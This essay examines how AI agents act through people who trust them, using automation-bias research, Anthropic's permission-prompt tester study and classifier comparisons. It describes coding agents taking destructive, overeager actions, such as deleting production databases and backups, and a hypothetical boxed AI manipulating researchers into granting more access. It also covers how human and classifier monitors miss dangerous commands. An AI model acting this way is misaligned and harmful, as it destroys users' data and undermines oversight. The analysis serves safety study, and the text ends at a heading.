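# Measuring how much an AI can do through people who trust it

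## What it means for an AI to act through people

An AI system can act with its own tools, for instance by running a command or sending an email. It can also act through people, as when a programmer approves a command the system has written or a patient takes a medicine at the dose a chatbot suggested. Each of these is a human channel, a route by which an AI's output has an effect because a person approves it, carries it out or grants access. People often do so out of habit, without the system having to persuade them. This is convenient when the system is right, but it is a safety problem when the system is mistaken, when an attacker has taken control of it, or when it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

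The clearest cases involve coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run commands, edit files and install software. Many of them stop before a risky step and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action. Suppose such an agent wrongly concludes that a company's customer database is a leftover copy. It can't delete the database itself, so it shows the programmer the deletion command with a line of explanation. The programmer, who has already approved sixty commands that day, presses Enter, and the command deletes the database.

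Something close to this happened on February 26, 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, founder of the DataTalks.Club courses for data engineers, who described it on alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a "state file". His new laptop lacked that file, so Terraform started to build everything a second time. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the state file from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. When the agent proposed finishing the clean-up with one command, `terraform destroy`, because that would be "cleaner and simpler", the idea looked logical to him and he let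 it run. The state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had switched off the agent's permission checks, so he never clicked an approval prompt. He read the proposal, agreed with it and did not intervene. Fortune (2026) correctly traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but the loss also depended on him not stopping the agent, even though he teaches Terraform and had stopped the same agent earlier that evening.

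The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an incident two months later in which an agent misread a routine task and wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage. That agent had direct access and acted on its own, so the incident is a reason to worry about what agents can access, but it isn't evidence of how readily people agree to their requests.

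### Affordances and capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) provides a vocabulary for such cases. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wrote it as a guide to what auditors should check. They define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities in its environment that let it influence the world, such as internet access. They then distinguish three sets of capabilities, based on which affordances the system is assumed to have.

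Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can obtain them. A trained chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, although nobody can talk to it until someone loads it. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A model that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present situation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Six-digit addition is a reachable capability for this model because it can navigate to a calculator.

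Everything a system can do now (the contextual set) is also in the reachable set. Everything in the reachable set is in turn something the system could do under some set of affordances (the absolute set). Giving a system more affordances enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but does not change the absolute set. None of the three sets describes what the system tends to do, which Sharkey and colleagues call its propensities. An estimate of how much an agent could do through its users is therefore not evidence that it would try.

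In the invented case of the customer database, deletion was outside the agent's contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones, because the agent could get the programmer's approval by asking. One could object that a programmer who always presses Enter is already among the agent's present affordances. The definitions do not settle this, but it makes little practical difference, because when approval is almost certain, having to ask for a power differs from having it by little more than a keystroke.

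In their framework, Sharkey and colleagues include "monitors (and the people looking at them)" with robotic actuators among the physical interfaces that can receive a system's outputs. They also suggest guardrails that would make an advanced agent request human permission before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code. The person at the screen is therefore both a means by which the system acts and a check on its actions. How well that check works depends on whether the person refuses the right requests.

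The same paper also describes a system whose only access to the outside world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. If its absolute capabilities are great enough, it might manipulate the researchers into giving it more access, such as an internet connection. Such a system would have small contextual capabilities but dangerously large reachable ones. The paper concludes that experiments which deliberately draw out dangerous behaviour need tighter restrictions as systems become more capable.

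### Default trust, persuasion and deliberate grants

The system at the terminal needs great skill to get its access by manipulation. Default trust, which means accepting a request out of habit or because of a product setting without judging that particular request, requires much less. A mediocre system can benefit from it, and so can one that has no plan and is simply wrong. What a system can reach through persuasion grows with its own abilities, while what it can reach through default trust grows with the habits of the people around it, which can change while the model stays the same.

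A rough test for separating default trust from persuasion is to put the same request to people once in neutral words and once with the strongest argument or pressure the system can produce. Any increase in agreement under the second wording is due to persuasion. The share who agree to the neutral request without being persuaded is an upper limit on default trust, because some of them will have thought about it carefully. Real cases can be mixed. The agent gave Grigorev a reason for the destroy command, and the reason appealed to him. But it was an ordinary technical explanation, sound on the assumption they were both working from, and nothing in his account suggests that the agent was trying to overcome any resistance.

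Default trust also differs from access that a developer grants on purpose. When a company decides to give its agent a web browser, someone has considered that tool, and an auditor can examine the decision. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* assigns such decisions to deployment audits, which aim to prevent people from intentionally giving a system excessive affordances. Security audits deal with affordances that a system gets unintentionally, for example through a leak. Default trust fits neither category well. The developer chose to let the agent ask, and the user chose to say yes, but nobody may have considered the particular command. A standing permission, a setting that lets an agent take a whole class of actions without asking each time, is a borderline case because the user grants it deliberately, but months later it still allows requests that the user never sees.

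### Why saying yes is usually right

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. People can trust an agent without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it, because workload, lack of time and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. For example, a tired user may approve a command from an agent she doesn't trust. Records of approvals therefore measure reliance, and the term "default trust" strictly speaking refers to reliance too.

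Lee and See say that trust is useful because it replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. Someone who verified every step of an agent's work might as well do the work. They also stress that people can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and eventually ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A campaign to make people refuse more often would make the second kind of error more common.

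Most of what coding agents and similar agents ask for is also harmless, or at least repairable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that AI agents took through the company's API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A reversible action can still be a mistake, but a less serious one. If nearly all requests are fine, a reviewer with perfect judgment would approve nearly all of them, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself an error.

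### Bookkeeping for one channel

To ask how large a human channel is, it helps to break it into four factors:

expected effects = requests made × acceptance rate × fidelity × share not caught or undone in time

The estimates that follow multiply four factors, a bookkeeping method rather than an established law. The first is the number of times the system makes a given kind of request over some period. The second, the acceptance rate, is the share of those requests that people let through or act on. The third is fidelity, or how closely what the person does matches what the system proposed. A command that runs exactly as written has a fidelity of one, while a cook's fidelity is well below that if they only half-remember a chatbot's instructions. In the calculation, fidelity is the share of accepted requests carried out closely enough to have the proposed effect. The last factor is the share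 of completed actions that nobody catches or reverses before the harm is done.

Suppose a coding agent at a large firm makes 200 mistaken requests to delete data in a year. Programmers approve 80% of them, or 160. In a tenth of those cases, the programmer first edits the command in a way that happens to prevent the deletion, so fidelity is 0.9 and 144 deletions go ahead. Thanks to backups and attentive colleagues, three quarters of these are reversed in time, which leaves 36 lasting deletions. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

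The product is correct as long as each share is measured among the cases that got past the previous step. It may be wrong when the factors come from different places, such as an acceptance rate from laboratory volunteers and a recovery rate from one firm's backups, because nobody knows whether both would hold for the same people and the same requests. The formula also counts effects without weighting them by severity, so each kind of request needs its own total. A lost scratch file shouldn't be added to a lost customer database. An expected number also doesn't show whether effects are clustered. If thousands of users run the same model and it has one flaw, an average of 36 effects a year could mean several years with few effects, followed by many in a single week.

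In Grigorev's case, the result depends on what counts as "in time". He accepted the agent's one request, and the command ran exactly as proposed. Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the platform, then found a hidden copy of the database and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. The expected effect that survived was zero if counted as lost data, but one if counted as a day without a course platform for students who were then working through their final modules. A leaked password or a payment to a stranger might be impossible to reverse.

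His repairs afterwards affect different factors. He wrote on alexeyondata that he would review every Terraform plan and run every destructive command himself, which affects the acceptance rate. Deletion protection and backups outside Terraform's control affect the last factor. He also moved the new project into a separate Terraform setup, so a mistaken request about one site could no longer take down the other. In the Rootly interview he stressed cutting off access most, because an agent that can't run one command may find another that does the same thing. He intends to keep using the tool, which saves him a lot of time.

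### Ordinary requests and harmful ones

The acceptance rate in the formula has to be the rate for the kind of request in question, which for safety usually means harmful requests. Companies can most easily observe the rate across all requests, nearly all of which are ordinary, and that rate can be very different from the rate for harmful ones.

Suppose the programmers at the firm with 200 mistaken deletion requests also receive 20,000 harmless requests and approve 98% of them. Their overall approval rate would be 97.0% if they refused every mistaken deletion and 98.0% if they approved every one. That one-point difference would correspond to an increase from zero to 45 lasting deletions.

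The best-known number on the subject comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether users check the prompts carefully or never read them. Anthropic suspects that many users click reflexively, but grants that most of the commands were probably safe. Other figures on the same page are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are able to say no. In the company's experiment, paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

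Reviewers may reject harmful requests more often than ordinary ones, because a strange command can stand out, but they may also approve both equally often. An agent that makes an honest mistake usually gives a plausible explanation for its request, since it would not have made the mistake otherwise, and an attacker who controls an agent can make a harmful command look routine. Harmful requests are also rare, so a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless ones has had little practice at refusing, and may have approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests.

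Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do, and say it has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in that capability. A user who thinks "this agent is nearly always right" may be perfectly calibrated on average but have almost no resolution, and so approve the one bad request as readily as the other thousand.

### Where the numbers can come from

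Estimates of the four factors draw on telemetry, surveys and experiments. Telemetry, the records of use that a product collects automatically, covers enormous numbers of real people doing real work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used it to study more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that secures a connection to a website. These results went against a common opinion that people ignore such warnings. The difference between the two browsers' rates for malware and phishing also means that no single rate of human acceptance applies to every product.

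Telemetry usually doesn't show whether a person responded correctly to a request. A user who continued past a warning may have known the site and been right, but the logs record only the click, not what the person read or thought. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy reports similar limits. All the traffic came from one provider, and privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the underlying data, so Claude classified it. The researchers saw most actions in isolation, could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample really took place, and could not see any human review that a customer might carry out later. Telemetry is good for counting requests and measuring the ordinary acceptance rate, but weaker for anything beyond that.

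Surveys can find effects that no product logs. If someone reads a chatbot's advice and then changes a dose or leaves a job, the company that runs the chatbot may never learn of it, and the practical way to find out is to ask. The answers depend on memory and on how people like to see themselves. Default trust is especially hard to recall, because a person who approves something without thinking about it has little to remember. Surveys are better at establishing that a channel exists, and roughly how many people use it, than at measuring how often those people check the AI's output. A first-hand account like Grigorev's has some of the same weaknesses, but it explains why each step seemed sensible at the time, which logs and questionnaires usually don't.

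Experiments are the best way to measure how often people accept harmful requests, because the experimenter plants the request and knows that it is harmful. They can also isolate causes. Google tested a new design for Chrome's SSL warning in a field experiment before releasing it, and the share of users who heeded the warning then rose from 37% to 62%, a large effect for a change of wording and layout. But experiments are artificial. Participants may know that someone is watching them, which could make them more careful, or they may reason that nothing in a test can go wrong, which could make them less careful. For ethical reasons, experimenters must also prevent the planted harm, so an experiment that ends at the click can't measure how much damage people would have caught or undone afterwards. Researchers accepted these limits long before coding agents existed, when they began to study automation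 bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence.

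## Early experiments with pilots, monitors and a robot guide

Much of the early work came from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were planning routes, navigating and detecting faults, and part of a pilot's job was to monitor them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US scheme that collects incident reports from crews, used the word "complacency" for people who assumed without good reason that everything was in order and stopped looking. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance.

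Across two experiments, 40 people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied.

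Some people in the constant group had a poor routine, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. People may keep looking if a routine regularly gets worse. Divided attention also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. They could see the failures, but they looked less when they had other work to do. A programmer who answers an agent's prompts between other jobs is in a similar position.

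Reports from real flights fit this explanation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task. The review also covers an experiment with 40 students, which suggests that some people are more prone to complacency than others. Students who scored above the median on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring an automated system and tended to be more easily bored.

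### Errors of omission and commission

The participants in the 1993 experiments made what psychologists later called omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A programmer who overlooks a bug because an AI code reviewer did not flag it makes the same kind of error. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it, such as approving a coding agent's mistaken deletion.

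*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. She, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could avoid either error by glancing at the instruments.

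Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one of these students followed none, and 23% followed all six. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with some entries calculated by subtraction from the reported averages.

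| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore improved the overall score while causing errors that people without it almost never made. People using it gave about 0.13 more correct responses per ordinary event and about 0.52 fewer per faulty event. At those rates, the aid would stop being worth having once about a fifth of all events were faulty, assuming that people kept behaving the same way and that all events mattered equally. Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent, because one wrong deletion can outweigh hundreds of useful commands, and an attacker who controls an agent can choose when it goes wrong.

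The students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. They still followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted the aid too little for its actual reliability but relied on it too much. Such users already believe that the aid makes mistakes, so they would learn nothing new from a warning that it does.

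Responsibility may be a better explanation. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. However, the students reported this feeling after the task, so some may have formed it afterwards to explain their behaviour to themselves.

Low stakes are another possible explanation. The students took part for course credit and a missed gauge harmed nobody, so they might reasonably have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. Experiments with professionals partly address this objection.

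### Accountability, training and a second pair of eyes

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots through simulated flights in "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens. The flights included opportunities for both kinds of error. The researchers also held some pilots more accountable than others for their performance, expecting this to make them more careful, but it had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation made fewer errors and checked the automation against other instruments more often.

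The accountability that the experimenters imposed did not go with more checking, but pilots who already felt accountable did check more. The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and it may run the other way, since careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. The result gives little support to the idea that a company can get users to check an agent's work by telling them they are responsible for it. Stronger accountability, with real consequences for a pilot's career, might have worked better.

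Skitka tested other remedies on 144 students, using the same simulation. Some worked alone and some in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could verify instructions, some that they must, and some heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Neither the second person nor the "Verify" label made a significant difference. Students who learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. Ordering students to verify did not significantly reduce either error.

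The second person's failure is less surprising because the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to watch the display. The experiment therefore tested a busy second reviewer, which is a fair model of a colleague who looks over a code change between meetings, but not of someone whose only job is to find faults.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is more pessimistic about remedies. It reports automation bias in novices, experts and teams, and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a one-third cut in commission errors would still matter where each error has serious consequences.

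Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user's attitude is at fault, and so leads organisations to favour training and new procedures. Some of the causes have nothing to do with attitude. For example, a person who has to watch three tasks at once will miss things whatever their attitude, and the remedy may be to give them fewer tasks or a better display.

### The robot in the smoke

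In all these experiments people sat at a display and had time to get used to the aid. Paul Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech tested something closer to deference in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and asked them to follow a robot to a conference room. The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. In some runs it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

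While the volunteer read a magazine article behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through was marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

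The robot did nothing to persuade people, so this was a fairly pure case of default trust. Robinette had expected people to abandon a robot that had just got lost. In his team's earlier studies, people did lose trust in a robot after it made a mistake. Robinette (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task, and Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, say that one mistake can cause a large loss. Those studies did not put people in a realistic emergency. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers guessed that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure.

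The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations the researchers thought possible: participants might have known they were in no real danger, or might have followed the robot out of politeness or because they believed the experiment required it. Obedience to the experimenter is hard to rule out because the experimenter had just told participants to follow the same robot. Following it also wasn't clearly foolish, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting may still be able to find the back exit.

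The follow-up tests weaken that last defence. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers could stop people following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself, and even then some people followed it.

The 100% result is also imprecise, because only about 13 people had seen the robot fail. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow a robot in that situation, about one in 18 groups of that size would include no one who refused. So the experiment shows that following was common, but the true rate could be 80% or 99%.

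Wagner, one of the robot study's researchers, warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that laboratory results may not carry over to people fleeing a real threat. Outside his own group's work, he knew of only one experiment in which a physical robot guided people in an evacuation, and that robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. The rate at which people followed a robot varied widely between set-ups, as rates did with browser warnings.

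### When people ignore good automation

Besides overtrust, researchers have studied disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false, and people will soon learn to ignore them.

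Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley that found both problems. Students corrected the position of a drifting marker while sorting characters into letters and numbers, and could hand the sorting over to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions, and 50% did under a heavy workload. Some of that reluctance was sensible, because a system that is right half the time is useless for telling letters from numbers. But the students did not use the automation less after it failed, and in a later experiment a third of the pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing.

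A simple rule for how much to check is to compare the cost of checking with the loss it would prevent:

check when chance of a fault × loss if it goes unnoticed > cost of checking

Suppose an agent is wrong once in a hundred requests and a check takes one minute. If a mistake takes an hour to repair, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes per request, so the check isn't worthwhile. If a mistake takes a hundred hours to repair, the expected loss is an hour, and the check is clearly worthwhile. This comparison optimistically assumes that a check always finds the fault, but it shows that the right amount of checking depends on both the stakes of each request and how often the agent is right.

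### The same errors with newer AI

People still make commission errors with newer technology. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant that gave wrong answers on some of the scans. On those scans, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80% to about 22%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from nearly 80% to 45%.

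*Bias in the Loop* studied the same question in office work, with 2,784 participants, many times more than any of the older experiments. Participants saw tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions alongside values that an AI had extracted, and accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. As in Skitka's simulation, the evidence needed to catch a mistake was on the screen. Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, so they could not adjust their answers to fit what they did in the task. *Bias in the Loop* warns that reviewing AI output in this way can trigger biases that make people's decisions worse.

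In the closest comparison for coding agents, Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of planted commands. Skitka's students resisted about 35% of their aid's wrong instructions, even though they knew the aid could be wrong and had instruments that were always right. The difference between the two figures can't be attributed to language models alone, because the tasks and the people also differed. The testers' performance also declined over longer sessions, as one would expect from the 1993 experiments.

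## A dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

Anthropic published that experiment on August 7, 2026, in the article that announced a new default for Claude Code. New sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action is safe, answers permission prompts instead of the user. To show that this was at least as safe as having an average user answer them, Anthropic needed to know how well an average user does it.

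The experimenters hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

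The testers refused the command 143 times and approved it 910 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance would shift their catch rate by about two percentage points either way. Any serious error in it would have to come from who the testers were and the situation they were in.

### Adding a person to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These counts are enough to reconstruct the full table.

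| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used the classifier alone would have let 116 of these commands through (11.0%). If it had also required a person's approval, it would have let 110 through (10.4%). The person would have stopped one extra command for every 175 sessions that contained a dangerous one, and would have had to answer every prompt in those sessions.

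Multiplying the miss rates of stacked safety checks, as people often do, is correct only if the checks fail independently. Here, multiplying 86.4% by 11.0% predicts that about 100 commands would get through. In fact 110 did, because the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5.2%. With so few refusals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but a gap this large would be unlikely if the failures were unrelated. Perhaps both checks depend on a command looking dangerous, so one that resembles routine work gets past both. Anyone estimating how many of a good classifier's misses a human reviewer would catch should therefore start from about one in twenty, rather than the overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

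Another way to combine them is to have the classifier flag suspicious commands and let a person decide. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked, so people who behaved as they did would overrule 85% of its correct warnings. Real users would probably do better, because a warning would give them a reason to look closely, which the testers didn't have. Claude sometimes does ask the user for approval after a block, but Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of users who then agree.

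The 89% needs context too, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

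Such cases are harder than the "clearly dangerous" commands in the tester study. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 such prompts, which had a clear aim but an unclear limit on what the agent could touch. According to a summary in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far.

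### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, so the share of refusals more than halved in under five months. This could be because users became less careful, the agent's requests improved, or the more careful users moved to other settings, and the totals don't show which.

They also can't show how often harmful commands get through, for the same reason as in the example of the mistaken deletion requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, approving all the harmful ones instead of refusing them all raises the overall approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

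A reviewer can have a high approval rate and still check well. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far. Its approval rate alone would make it look more careless than Claude Code's users.

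Those users are a concern because the testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If both figures held for the same people, an approval would carry very little information. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, the proportion among approved prompts would be 0.86/0.97, or about 0.89 in 1,000, so human review would have lowered the proportion by only 11%. A refusal would be more informative, because dangerous commands would be about 4.5 times as common among refused prompts as among all prompts, but more than 99% of refusals would still be of harmless commands.

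But the 97% comes from users responding to whatever their agents asked while working on their own projects, while the 86.4% comes from paid testers responding to one planted command. Real users might approve dangerous commands much less often than the testers did, or more often. A better comparison would use the testers' approval rate for ordinary prompts in the same sessions, which Anthropic's article omits. That rate would also show how many of the 143 refusals were due to the danger. If testers refused 3% of all prompts, as real users do, about 32 of those refusals would have happened even if the command had been harmless.

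### Would programmers do better on their own code?

The testers had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. It's unclear which of these had the larger effect on how careful they were.

The testers' expertise is also uncertain. They are professional testers in the article's text but "paid developers" in the chart's caption, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog. A programmer who maintains a live database would presumably recognise a destructive command more often than someone whose job is to try out apps.

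Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish consistently careful people from those who happened to catch that one. Perhaps about 14% of people nearly always catch such commands and the rest almost never do, or perhaps everyone has a 14% chance each time. If shown ten dangerous commands, most people would stop none in the first case, while 77% would stop at least one in the second. A company could address the first case by choosing its reviewers well, but that wouldn't help in the second.

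Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It built the classifier, paid for the study and used the comparison to justify a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. That is a good reason to want a replication, though the result is not surprising on other grounds. Willison readily accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he pointed out that 11% of the commands would still have passed the classifier. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

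Other researchers have measured how often people approve harmful requests, and most of them found lower rates.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated office agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which nobody had asked for. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

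| Experiment | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | one per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | half | 55.0% |
| Yan, people asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Wauters, browser game | about a third | about a third |
| Hossain and colleagues, most detailed prompt | half | 24.2% |

These studies define harm differently. Yan's unrequested actions include a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who were asked about every action, 88% approved the call, and many may have been glad of it. Still, much of the gap probably arises because Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats and met one every few seconds. When harmful requests are that common, people expect them and refuse more often, including when they shouldn't. The players blocked a routine command for clearing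 out old build files 45% of the time.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic that didn't prime people for a security test, also found very low vigilance. Only 8.6% of its 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent. Noticing an attack is different from refusing a command, so this figure is not directly comparable to a refusal rate. But a programmer in the middle of a project is more like these participants than like someone playing a game about threats, and dangerous requests in real work are much rarer than one per session. An acceptance rate near Anthropic's 86% is therefore a better starting point than 40% for estimating default trust, with a wide margin because people may act differently when their own data is at stake.

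### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company.

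Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level the company tested.

This comparison is more realistic than the tester study, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may not flag manual and auto sessions equally often. Suppose each mode produced 63 sessions with serious harm, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the amount of harm was the same. Something like this could happen because auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, and a longer session contains more for the monitoring to flag. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, in which case auto mode's advantage would be even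 larger than the percentages suggest.

Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. And a harmful action in a manual session may have run under a standing permission, without a prompt for the user to read. A count of harmful actions per thousand sessions, with users assigned to each mode at random, would avoid most of these problems. Until someone publishes one, the 6.3% is evidence that serious harm gets past manual approval, but only weak evidence of how much more often this happens than in auto mode.

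### Does attention run out?

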